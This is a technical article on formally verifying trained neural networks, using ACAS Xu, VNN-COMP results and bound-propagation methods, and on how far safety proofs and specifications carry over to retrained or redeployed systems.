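# Formal verification of machine-learned components and the reuse of safety proofs

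## What is a proof about a learned component, and what would it mean to reuse it?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips and handwritten programs. Since about 2010, researchers have tried to extend it to learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Most are neural networks whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends. Examples include a network that detects pedestrians for a car and one that tells a drone which way to turn.

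Proofs of this kind take a lot of work, and developers rarely leave the component or its setting unchanged. They retrain the component, move it to a different chip or fit it into a different vehicle. How much of the old proof they can reuse then depends on its assumptions.

### A program that nobody designed

A neural network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a table of weights A, a list of constants b (the biases) and an activation function f. The layer turns a list of numbers x into f(Ax + b), which becomes the input of the next layer. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

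Bollig gives two tiny networks with the same layout, each with two inputs, three nodes in the middle and one output. Written out, the first is

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the network computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is simply the larger of the two inputs. The other network has less tidy weights:

output = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

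Anyone with a pocket calculator can follow every step of this formula, but it is much harder to tell what the formula is for. In Bollig's three examples, the inputs 3 and 2 give 3.049, 4 and 9 give 9.026, and 4 and 93 give 92.79. Each output is close to the larger input, which suggests that the formula approximates the maximum. But for −5 and −4, all three ReLU terms are zero and the output is 0.07, far from the maximum of −4.

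*Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan's guidance on autonomous vehicles, explains why trained networks are difficult to verify. In traditional formal methods, engineers infer what a system does from how people designed and built it, but the design of a learned system determines only how it will learn, not what it will learn.

The untidy network also shows the difference between testing and proof. Three tests supported a guess and a fourth refuted it, and no number of tests could cover all pairs of real numbers. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recalls Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, we can prove that the untidy network's output is never below 0.07. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, and the weights in front of the three ReLU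 terms (0.24, 0.84 and 0.97) are all positive, so the terms can only add to the final 0.07. The argument doesn't require knowing what the network is for. It fails for the tidy network, which outputs −4 when given −5 and −4.

### The five premises

The standard test case in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first built it around a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds), passes them through 300 ReLU nodes and gives a score to each of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

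Earlier certification work had tested such a system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered that insufficient because faults could lie anywhere in a continuous range of inputs, so they built a verifier to look for proofs. One result, covering 42 networks, is that none of them outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed.

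A proof about a learned component is conditional. It shows that a property holds given specific weights, a set of inputs, a formula for the property, the arithmetic used and a model of the surroundings. Each of these five premises can fail separately.

The weights are the easiest premise to check and to break. Katz and colleagues also tested whether "clear of conflict" can ever receive the worst of the five scores when the intruder is far away and much slower. They found that it can in 35 of the networks they tested, but not in another with the same layout and task.

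A proof covers only the inputs in its stated set. Katz and colleagues proved that an ACAS Xu network keeps the same advisory around one chosen input as long as no input value moves by more than 0.025 (on the network's own scale); at 0.05 they found a change of advice. A network is called locally robust when its answer stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of a given one. For a car's camera, the proof would cover slightly altered versions of one photograph. Khlaaf and Ryan object that nobody can list in advance all the scenes around which the answer should be stable, and they doubt that such proofs support much of a safety case. Their objection is fair, and a better verifier would not resolve it.

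A verifier takes the formula expressing a property as given, so people must judge whether it captures safety. The failure on 35 networks turned out to be a fault in the formula, which was too strict. The engineers later accepted the behaviour because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. A counterexample revealed that mistake, but a formula that is too lax produces no counterexample at all. For a car's perception, there may be no adequate formula. Bollig remarks that anyone able to write down exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network.

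The premise about machine arithmetic is easier to miss. Katz and colleagues model the networks with real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but an aircraft's computer rounds at every step. The advice depends on which of five scores is lowest, so a rounding error could in principle change the advice when the two lowest scores are almost equal.

The last element is the environment model, the mathematical description of the world in which the system is to be safe. Katz and colleagues left to later work the question of whether following the advice avoids collisions. Bak and Tran (2022) addressed it in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They point out that most earlier studies prove properties of a single output for a single input. They instead analysed the closed loop, in which each advisory moves the aircraft and the new positions become the next input,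 and found cases that end in a collision. The earlier theorems remain true, since none of them was about collisions.

A proof also depends on the program that produced it. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. Many fast verifiers give up completeness. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual kind, which computes a region sure to contain every possible output and proves the property if the whole region satisfies it. The region may also contain outputs the network can't produce, and if any of these violate the property, the verifier can't prove it even when it is true. Reluplex is designed to give a definite answer whether the property is true or false, but on one property it settled 41 networks and ran out of time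 on the other four.

Unsoundness in a verifier is more dangerous than incompleteness, because a false proof of safety could lead to the loss of an aircraft, whereas an incomplete verifier may only fail to give an answer. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues concede that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. This matters even more when a proof is reused, because any error would affect every system that relies on it.

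### Four things that can carry over

When engineers say that they have "reused a proof", they may mean any of four things, and the differences in value are large.

| Reusable item | What the new system gains | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A precise question | Find a proof or a counterexample from scratch |
| Work of finding the proof | A quicker search, if the new problem resembles the old one | Complete the search, which may still fail |
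| Certificate | A proof without a search, if the record still fits | Run the checker on the new system |
| Conclusion | The property itself | Confirm that all five premises hold |

A specification formally states which inputs are under consideration and what must be true of the outputs. A certificate is a record of a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The check doesn't depend on the reliability of whatever found the proof, which is also why Donaldson is content to let language models write proofs.

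The untidy network can illustrate all four. Its specification is "for all pairs of real numbers, the output is at least 0.07". The tidy network can be checked against the same specification but fails it, so only the specification carries over. The hard part of the proof was thinking to look at the signs of the last weights, and the same idea is worth trying on any network with ReLU nodes. A certificate might consist of the three positive weights and the final constant, which a checker can compare with those of the network it is given. The conclusion carries over to every device that runs the same formula in the same arithmetic. It also covers any smaller set of inputs and any weaker property, such as "the output is never negative".

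Reusing the conclusion is the strongest kind of reuse because it alone establishes the property without a new proof or a new check of an old one. It is also the most demanding, because every premise must still hold.

Readers can easily mistake a proof about one system for a guarantee about others, partly because one specification often serves many systems. A result such as "the property holds for 42 networks" stands for 42 separate proofs, though it reads like one theorem. Das and colleagues use "proof sharing" to mean saving work when verifying a single network, but the term could easily suggest a guarantee that moves from one system to another. In their method, the verifier stores a region of the network's intermediate values from which it has already proved the property. On a later question about the same network, it can stop early if the new values fall inside that region. It still has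 to compute those values and check that they fit.

### How ordinary software does it

Contracts let programmers reuse what has been proved about ordinary software. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. For example, a library function that looks up a name in a list might assume that the list is alphabetical and guarantee that it will return the right position or report that the name is missing. Once someone has proved that the function meets this contract, the author of any program that calls it only has to show that the list is in order, and can rely on the guarantee without examining the function's code. If a programmer later rewrites the function to run faster, the new version needs a proof against the old contract, but the callers' proofs remain valid.

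The best-documented large case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. The seL4 team proved, with a computer checking each step, that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that building the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20.5. Of those 20.5, 9 went into general tools and libraries, and the team expected that, by reusing earlier work, a comparable proof for a new kernel would take only 6.

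The team reused conclusions later, when they wanted to prove integrity, roughly that no program can alter data without permission. They proved it of the short abstract specification, and the existing theorem extended the result to the code with "no additional effort". The proof took 7.4 person-months, which the team estimated was an order of magnitude less than proving integrity directly on the code. Confidentiality, which concerns what a program can find out, was harder. The abstract specification left some choices open, and an implementation could satisfy it while letting such a choice depend on a secret. The team had to rework the specification and its proofs, and the whole effort took 40.7 person-months. So even here, a conclusion about the specification carries over to the code only if the property is one that every implementation satisfying the specification must preserve.

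The proof still depends on premises. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed the kernel, counts 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C as verified; the rest run at start-up. Klein and colleagues also assume that the hardware works as described, but report that one development board kept producing interrupts (signals that require a response from the processor) that their model ruled out. Taken literally, the model would have justified deleting the code that handled those interrupts.

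After every change to the kernel, an automatic suite rechecks all the proofs and identifies those that need repair. Small local optimisations that took about a day to write took two or three days to verify. A redesign of the scheduler, which affected almost every place where the kernel decides what to run next, took nine person-months. Donaldson cites a worse case from the kernel's early years, in which a new kind of permission for replying to messages required around a person-year of new proof. The effort depends on how many other parts relied on what changed, and the number of edited lines is a poor guide to it.

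Donaldson quotes DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued in 1979 that there was no reason to expect a modified program to be any easier to verify than the original. The seL4 record refutes this for local edits and partly supports it for sweeping ones. With automatic provers, even renaming a variable can make a proof fail that previously succeeded. The theorem is still true after such an edit, but the prover has to search for a proof again.

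The remedy is to keep the parts small and the contracts narrow. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the engineering of verified software, reports that in the seL4 project the length of a proof grew with the square of the length of the property, and effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof. If that rule holds in general, verifying ten separate modules takes a tenth of the effort of verifying one block with a specification of the same total length. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) presents an operating system built on seL4 that is divided, for this reason, into modules that people can verify independently. By 2023 the proofs about seL4 had passed a million lines, according to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), and any team verifying a variant of the kernel had to leave most of them unchanged.

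### What training changes

A neural network has no such internal boundaries. In a conventional program, each function has a job that somebody can state, and therefore a contract that somebody can prove it meets. Nobody has specified what each of the 300 nodes in an ACAS Xu network should do. At best, there is a specification for the network as a whole. A verifier can compute what a single node does but has no specification to check it against, so there is no boundary inside the network at which a change could stop mattering.

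Retraining makes this worse because it can change every weight in a network at once, whereas a programmer who fixes a bug edits only a few lines. Katz and colleagues found an input on which one network contradicted the original lookup table, and the planned remedy was to retrain. If a retrained network replaces the old one, the earlier proofs no longer apply, because they assumed the old weights. This includes proofs of properties unrelated to the fault. The proofs about the other 44 networks still hold, because those are separate components with their own weights. Contracts can still hold between a network and the rest of the aircraft, but there are none inside the network.

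The more of a network a proof depends on, the more easily retraining can invalidate it. The untidy network contains 13 constants (nine weights and four biases, three of them zero). The proof that its output never drops below 0.07 uses only four of them: the final bias and the signs of the last three weights. Retraining could change the other nine in any way and the proof would still hold. A claim that the output stays close to the larger input would be far more useful, but retraining could break it far more easily because it depends on nearly all 13 constants.

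## How is a property of a trained network proved?

A proof about a network starts from a question that a program can settle. Write f for the function the network computes, X for the set of inputs and ψ for the property of the output. The claim is

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

In practice, verifiers search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). If the verifier can show that none exists, the property holds. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network once on that input.

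For local robustness, X is the set of inputs within a distance ε of a given input x₀, and ψ requires the class of x₀ to keep the highest score. Bollig also writes fairness and equivalence this way. Fairness requires, for example, that two loan applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity get the same decision, and equivalence requires that a small network always pick the same class as a larger one. Both properties compare two outputs, so the verifier treats two networks, or two copies of one, as a single bigger network.

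Until 2020 every verifier had its own file format. Most now use two standard formats, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the property to be checked. Anyone can therefore check the same property on a new network by replacing only the ONNX file, provided that the inputs and outputs still mean the same things.

### Decidable, but hard

For a ReLU network with fixed weights, there is a procedure that always ends with the right answer. Each ReLU node has two cases, which Bollig writes, with z for the weighted sum of its inputs, as

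(z ≤ 0 and output = 0) or (z > 0 and output = z).

Together, these formulas for all the nodes describe the whole network using only sums, multiplication by constants, comparisons and logical words. Logicians call this language linear real arithmetic and have known for decades how to decide whether any sentence in it is true.

Fixing each ReLU node as on (z > 0) or off makes the network a linear function. If the property is also linear, linear programming can determine whether any input with that on/off pattern violates it. A network with n ReLU nodes has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so a search through all of them must end. An ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes, which allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

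The guarantee depends on the type of network. For recurrent networks, which process sequences of any length, Bollig shows that even the basic question of whether the network accepts any input is undecidable. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid introduce exponentials, and according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the exact difficulty of that case is still an open question.

Katz and colleagues proved in the 2017 Reluplex paper that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which is strong evidence that no cleverer method can avoid the exponential search. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case, and a fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all of them.

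The proof starts from a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three alternatives, such as "a or not b or c". A ReLU network can evaluate such a clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

equals 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. Adding up these expressions counts the satisfied clauses. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, but the expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only at the two ends of that range, so the question can rule out everything in between. Asking whether the count can reach the total number of clauses is then the same as solving the 3-SAT problem, and a verifier that was always fast would solve 3-SAT fast.

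A single input is enough to show that a property fails. But nobody knows how to write a proof that no counterexample exists and keep it short for every network, so a certificate of safety may be very large.

But NP-completeness describes the worst case and is a poor guide to a typical one. The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, includes 100 test questions made from 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. In 2025, three of the seven competing tools settled all 100 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

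### Intervals

Practical verifiers delay enumerating on/off patterns for as long as they can. They start with bound propagation, which works layer by layer to compute ranges guaranteed to contain every value the network can take.

Here is a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂.

The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5. A person can see that, for any inputs, one of the two nodes is zero and the other gives the distance between the inputs, so y can't exceed 1. A verifier has to prove the claim by calculation.

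The cheapest calculation is interval bound propagation. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, take the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight. For the smallest value, do the reverse. If the inputs of a layer lie between l and u, its sums lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones and b the biases. A ReLU then raises any negative end of a range to zero.

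In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, as does h₂. Adding their ranges gives a range of 0 to 2 for y. Since the upper bound of 2 is more than 1.5, the method can't prove the claim, even though the claim is true.

Reaching 2 would require both nodes to output 1, so x₁ − x₂ would have to be both 1 and −1. The intervals describe each node separately, so they don't capture how the nodes depend on each other. In a deep network, every layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the widths can grow exponentially with depth.

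### Straight lines

In a more advanced method, the verifier computes two linear functions of the original inputs for each node, instead of a range of numbers. One function stays below the node's output and the other stays above it. The best-known methods of this kind are CROWN and its descendants.

A weighted sum is already linear, so only the ReLUs need attention. Suppose the verifier knows that a node's sum z lies between l and u. If both are positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and if both are negative, it outputs zero. Such a node is *stable*. If l is negative and u positive, the node is unstable, and the verifier encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two straight lines:

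αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The verifier then works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines, until it has a bound in terms of the inputs alone. This bound is linear, so its worst value over a box of inputs is easy to find.

In the example both nodes are unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1. The upper lines are

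h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2.

When the verifier adds them, the inputs cancel and y ≤ 1 remains. This proves the claim, and the bound is even exact.

This method can fail to prove a true claim. Suppose the second node is now h₂ = ReLU(d − 0.5), where d = x₁ − x₂, and the output is y = h₁ − h₂. As d grows, y rises from 0 to 0.5 and stays there, so the claim y ≤ 0.6 is true. The upper line for h₁ is still (d + 1)/2. Because h₂ is now subtracted, the verifier needs a *lower* line for it, α(d − 0.5), and must choose α. The bound on y is 1 with α = 0 and 1.5 with α = 1. The best choice, α = 0.5, gives 0.75, which is still too high to prove the claim.

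α-CROWN, a later version of the method, uses gradient ascent to improve the slope α at every node, much as training adjusts weights. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a bad choice can keep the verifier from finding a proof but can't make it unsound. Slopes found for one network are therefore safe to try on another, as long as the verifier recomputes the ranges l and u for the new network.

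*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of looseness in these methods, the straight line itself and the region over which the line has to be valid. α-CROWN chooses lines that are valid for every combination of values in a box, including combinations the network can never produce. If the specification limits the total (Euclidean) size of a change, the input set is a ball, and the corners of the box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is the number of inputs. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, that is a factor of about 55.

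Older methods based on semidefinite programming, a more powerful kind of optimisation, handle balls much better but become impractical beyond about 10,000 nodes, while linear bounds work on networks with millions. Chiu and colleagues combine the two by using regions that follow how each layer tilts the set. On five image classifiers trained without special smoothing, their method raised the share of images proved robust by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

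### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the question into cases and computes new bounds for each. This is called branch and bound, and it turns an incomplete method into a complete one.

Splitting the inputs on the sign of x₁ − x₂ lets intervals prove the claim for the first network, which they could not do alone. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. If x₁ < x₂, the roles are reversed and again y ≤ 1. The two cases cover every input, and both bounds are below 1.5, so the claim holds.

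The same split also completes the proof for the second network. If d is negative or zero, both nodes output zero and so does y. If d is positive, h₁ equals d, and the lower line with slope 1 gives h₂ ≥ d − 0.5. Subtracting gives y ≤ 0.5, which is below 0.6. The second node is still unstable in this case, since d − 0.5 may have either sign, but the verifier does not need to split it. Branch and bound can succeed on networks with far too many on/off patterns to list because a single bound often covers a very large number of them.

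A verifier commonly splits a problem either by fixing a node as on or off, as above, or by cutting the input set into smaller boxes. Cutting works well when there are few inputs. Halving each of the five input ranges of an ACAS Xu network makes 32 boxes, but halving each of the 3,072 ranges of a small image would make 2³⁰⁷². Verifiers for image networks therefore mostly split on nodes. If a verifier splits on every unstable node, each remaining case is linear, so the verifier can settle the question exactly, though it may run out of time long before that.

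Much of the progress since Reluplex has come from handling the cases quickly. Solving a linear program for every case would be slow, so β-CROWN builds the conditions of a case into the bound. In a case where z ≥ 0, for instance, adding βz to an upper bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0, and the verifier can tune β along with the slopes. This leaves only matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can run for thousands of cases in parallel. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, is named after the slopes (α) and the β values.

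Other techniques reduce the number of cases. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, records combinations of node states that turned out to be impossible and skips every later case that contains one. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues present a recent addition to α,β-CROWN that discards parts of a case that can't contain a counterexample. They report that this cut the running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

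### ACAS Xu, eight years on

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the collision avoidance networks. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Another forbids some advice, such as a strong turn when the two aircraft are far apart in height. Others require particular advice, such as a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

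Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. At VNN-COMP 2025, each tool had 116 seconds per problem. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum) solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47, and a fourth solved all but one. A MathWorks tutorial, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, now takes users of the company's commercial software through the exercise.

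Verifying networks of this size against properties of this kind is now routine. Each network still needs its own proof, so checking the four shared properties took 180 separate searches.

### The annual competition

ACAS Xu is one of the easier tests in VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification. The competition grew out of a 2019 workshop and has run every year since 2020, according to the organisers' website, VNN-COMP. The seventh edition took place in Lisbon in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the same basic arrangement as in earlier years, with shared file formats and the organisers running every tool on rented cloud machines. The figures that follow are from 2025.

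That year there were 25 benchmarks, each a group of related questions. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, with 2,699 questions in total. The other 9 were in an extended track. A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then scaled the results so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100.

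| Tool | Score | Questions answered correctly | Wrong answers, strict rule | Wrong answers, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

*Scores and correct answers follow the strict rule.*

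α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on one design, linear bound propagation on a GPU inside branch and bound.

The winner answered 95% of the questions. That figure helps compare the tools, but it is a poor estimate of how often a developer with a new network would get a proof. Two fifths of the questions came from a single benchmark about short texts, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and the winner solved all of those. The 124 questions it left open were all about image classifiers. The people who propose a benchmark also choose how wide the input sets are, and they have an interest in questions that some tool can answer within a time limit. However, the proposers of the two hardest image benchmarks made them harder by removing the images that a plain CROWN pass could already verify.

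The columns of wrong answers matter more than the ranking. They differ because rounding can make a counterexample work on one machine and fail on another. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it also worked on the organisers' machine, while the lenient rule allowed a tiny margin.

The SoundnessBench benchmark consists of 50 questions with counterexamples that its designers deliberately hid, so every "proved" verdict is wrong. NeuralSAT declared 12 of the questions proved, and CORA declared 18. The designers belong to the winning team, whose own tool found all 50 counterexamples. On a benchmark of image classifiers, NNV declared 190 of 200 questions proved, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of NNV's verdicts conflict with those counterexamples. This may be because NNV includes a statistical method that offers only probabilistic guarantees.

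SobolBox, by contrast, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports "proved" when it finds no counterexample, without attempting a proof. On the text benchmark it reported 795 of 1,080 questions as proved. The winner found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080, so at least 362 of SobolBox's "proved" verdicts conflict with a known counterexample. Sampling missed these even though the network had only 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters.

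### What counts as a large network

People usually measure a network by its parameters. For verification this is a poor guide, as the results of the 2025 winner show.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Input set | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Every state of the system within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 186 of 186 |
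| Image generator (cGAN) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Small ranges around chosen values | 21 of 21 |
| Indoor camera (Metaroom) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Tiny movements of the camera | 99 of 100 |
| Image classifier (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Each colour value changes by at most 1/255 | 125 of 200 |
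| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one pixel, several or all | 18 of 18 |

The largest network in the table, VGGNet16, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner solved all of the VGGNet16 questions and only 62.5% of the transformer questions. Vision transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU, and the designers of these two had already made them shallow and narrow so that they could be verified. They classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the proposers had filtered out the easy transformer questions, but parameter count alone clearly doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. Even VGGNet16 is tiny next to a language model with billions of parameters.

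The number of inputs is a separate limit. As it grows, splitting the input set becomes impractical and boxes fit balls less closely. In the extended track, a benchmark from Collins Aerospace has 1.2 million inputs. The winner solved all six of its questions by finding counterexamples, as it did for the 43 questions it solved about traffic signs. A tool can therefore solve a high share of questions without proving any property.

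The third limit is the width of the input set. In the Metaroom benchmark, for example, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees, which is less than any robot's camera moves in practice. A wider set makes more nodes unstable, and each unstable node loosens the bounds and may require another split. Chiu and colleagues note that linear methods typically lose their effectiveness for this reason as the permitted change grows. Wide sets are feasible when the network is very small, as with the controllers in the first row of the table, where the proof covers every state within the limits.

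More hardware helps with some of this. Verification needs the weights and the matrices of the linear bounds to fit in the memory of one GPU, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of splitting them across two GPUs. The first divides both the weights and the bound matrices, which cut the peak memory for one very wide network from about 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But the verifier had to fall back on intervals inside the divided layers. For a network with two layers, the bounds were practically the same as on one GPU, but with six layers they were off by more than 700. Bounds that loose are still sound but unlikely to prove anything.

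The other way is to store the weights in pieces and put each layer together only when the calculation reaches it. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Peak memory did not fall with branch and bound, where the verifier keeps slopes α for every node in every open case. In one test the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes and the weights only 1.5 megabytes, so dividing the weights of such a network has no useful effect on memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes.

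Two networks can also compute exactly the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify, because a verifier works from the weights. It can prove a property of one and fail to prove the same property of the other. A benchmark called Relusplitter takes networks from earlier competitions, including ACAS Xu, and turns stable nodes into unstable ones without changing any output. The winner solved only 78% of this benchmark, which mixes originals and rewritten versions, and the runner-up on it solved 35%.

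## Can safety be written down as a specification that serves more than one system?

How many systems one specification can serve depends mostly on what the numbers in its input set represent. They may be physical quantities (such as distances), the pixels of a single photograph, or the pixels of every photograph that shows a certain kind of scene.

### Rules about physical quantities

The ACAS Xu properties are about distances, angles and speeds, so they apply unchanged to any network that takes the same five measurements and scores the same advisories. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls such properties domain-specific, because they rely on what the numbers mean in the application.

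A smaller example shows where a rule like this comes from. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, model a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a crosswind. At every time step, a network receives the current and the previous sensor reading of the car's distance from the centre line, x and y, and outputs a change c in its sideways velocity. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 per step, the sensor is off by at most 0.25, and the car must never leave the road. The rule for the network is

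|c + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25.

The numbers look arbitrary, but they follow from the model. Write p₀ and p₁ for the last two positions, e₀ and e₁ for the sensor errors at those positions, and w for the next shift in the wind. The next position is

p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + w.

The rule forces c to equal y − 2x plus some remainder r smaller than 1.25. Since x = p₁ + e₁ and y = p₀ + e₀, the positions cancel and leave

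p₂ = r + w + e₀ − 2e₁.

This can get up to just under 1.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 3, which is half the width of the road. So if two successive positions are on the road, the next one is too, and the car stays on the road for ever.

The rule doesn't depend on layers or weights, so it fits any controller with these two inputs and this output, though not every car. For a road of half-width R, a wind shift of up to W and a sensor error of up to E, the same calculation allows the network a remainder of R − W − 3E. If the wind can shift by 1.5 instead of 1, the allowance drops from 1.25 to 0.75, and a network that passed the old check may be unsafe. With a sensor error of 0.7, the allowance is negative and no controller can satisfy a rule of this form. Engineers can reuse the form of the rule, but they have to recompute its constants for each road, climate and sensor.

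Some rules can be written without any physics. Global robustness, which requires that any two inputs that are close together get similar outputs, can be stated for any network. It is too strict for a classifier, because two inputs on either side of the boundary between two classes can be arbitrarily close and still get different answers. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a newer version, confidence-based robustness, that tolerates such changes near the boundary. A network can satisfy either version and still give wrong answers, because both test only consistency.

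### Rules around chosen examples

Local robustness avoids the boundary problem by considering one input at a time. Its formula has two parameters, the chosen input and the distance ε. The same formula can be used for every network and every set of images, but setting the parameters makes it a statement about one image. A developer who proves it for 10,000 photographs has 10,000 separate theorems, which almost certainly don't cover a new photograph.

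Researchers do this anyway because most possible inputs don't matter. Nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static, and a car's camera will never produce them. The inputs that a network will actually receive are called the data manifold. There is no reason to require any particular behaviour outside the manifold, so a good specification would cover only the manifold. But Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases the manifold has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is the union of small regions around the training images, a practice that Khlaaf and Ryan doubted could support a safety case.

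The substitute carries over to a retrained network, as long as the network still accepts images of the same size. It carries over badly to a new camera. If the lens is different or sits a metre higher, the old photographs no longer represent the images the network will receive. A verifier will still prove or refute the formulas, without warning that the photographs are out of date.

Local robustness also does not require the network's answer to be correct. A network that labels everything "pedestrian" satisfies the formula for every image and every ε. Requiring the correct label for each central image rules out that network, but someone must then label each of those images.

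### Rules about the world

"Stop for every pedestrian" sounds like the most portable rule of all, since it applies to every car on every street. In the notation of a verifier it would read

for all x in P, f(x) = brake,

where P is the set of all images that the car's camera can produce when there is a pedestrian in its path. The network f has an exact definition, and so does the command to brake. P has none. An image is a long list of numbers, and nobody has a formula that picks out the lists that show a pedestrian in any posture, coat and light. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) confirms that there is no established method for modelling the range of real images a system might encounter.

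P also depends on the camera, so even an exact definition of the set for one car would not work for a car with a different lens. Both cars could use the same English sentence, but each would need its own formal specification.

### Does the need for learning rule out a specification?

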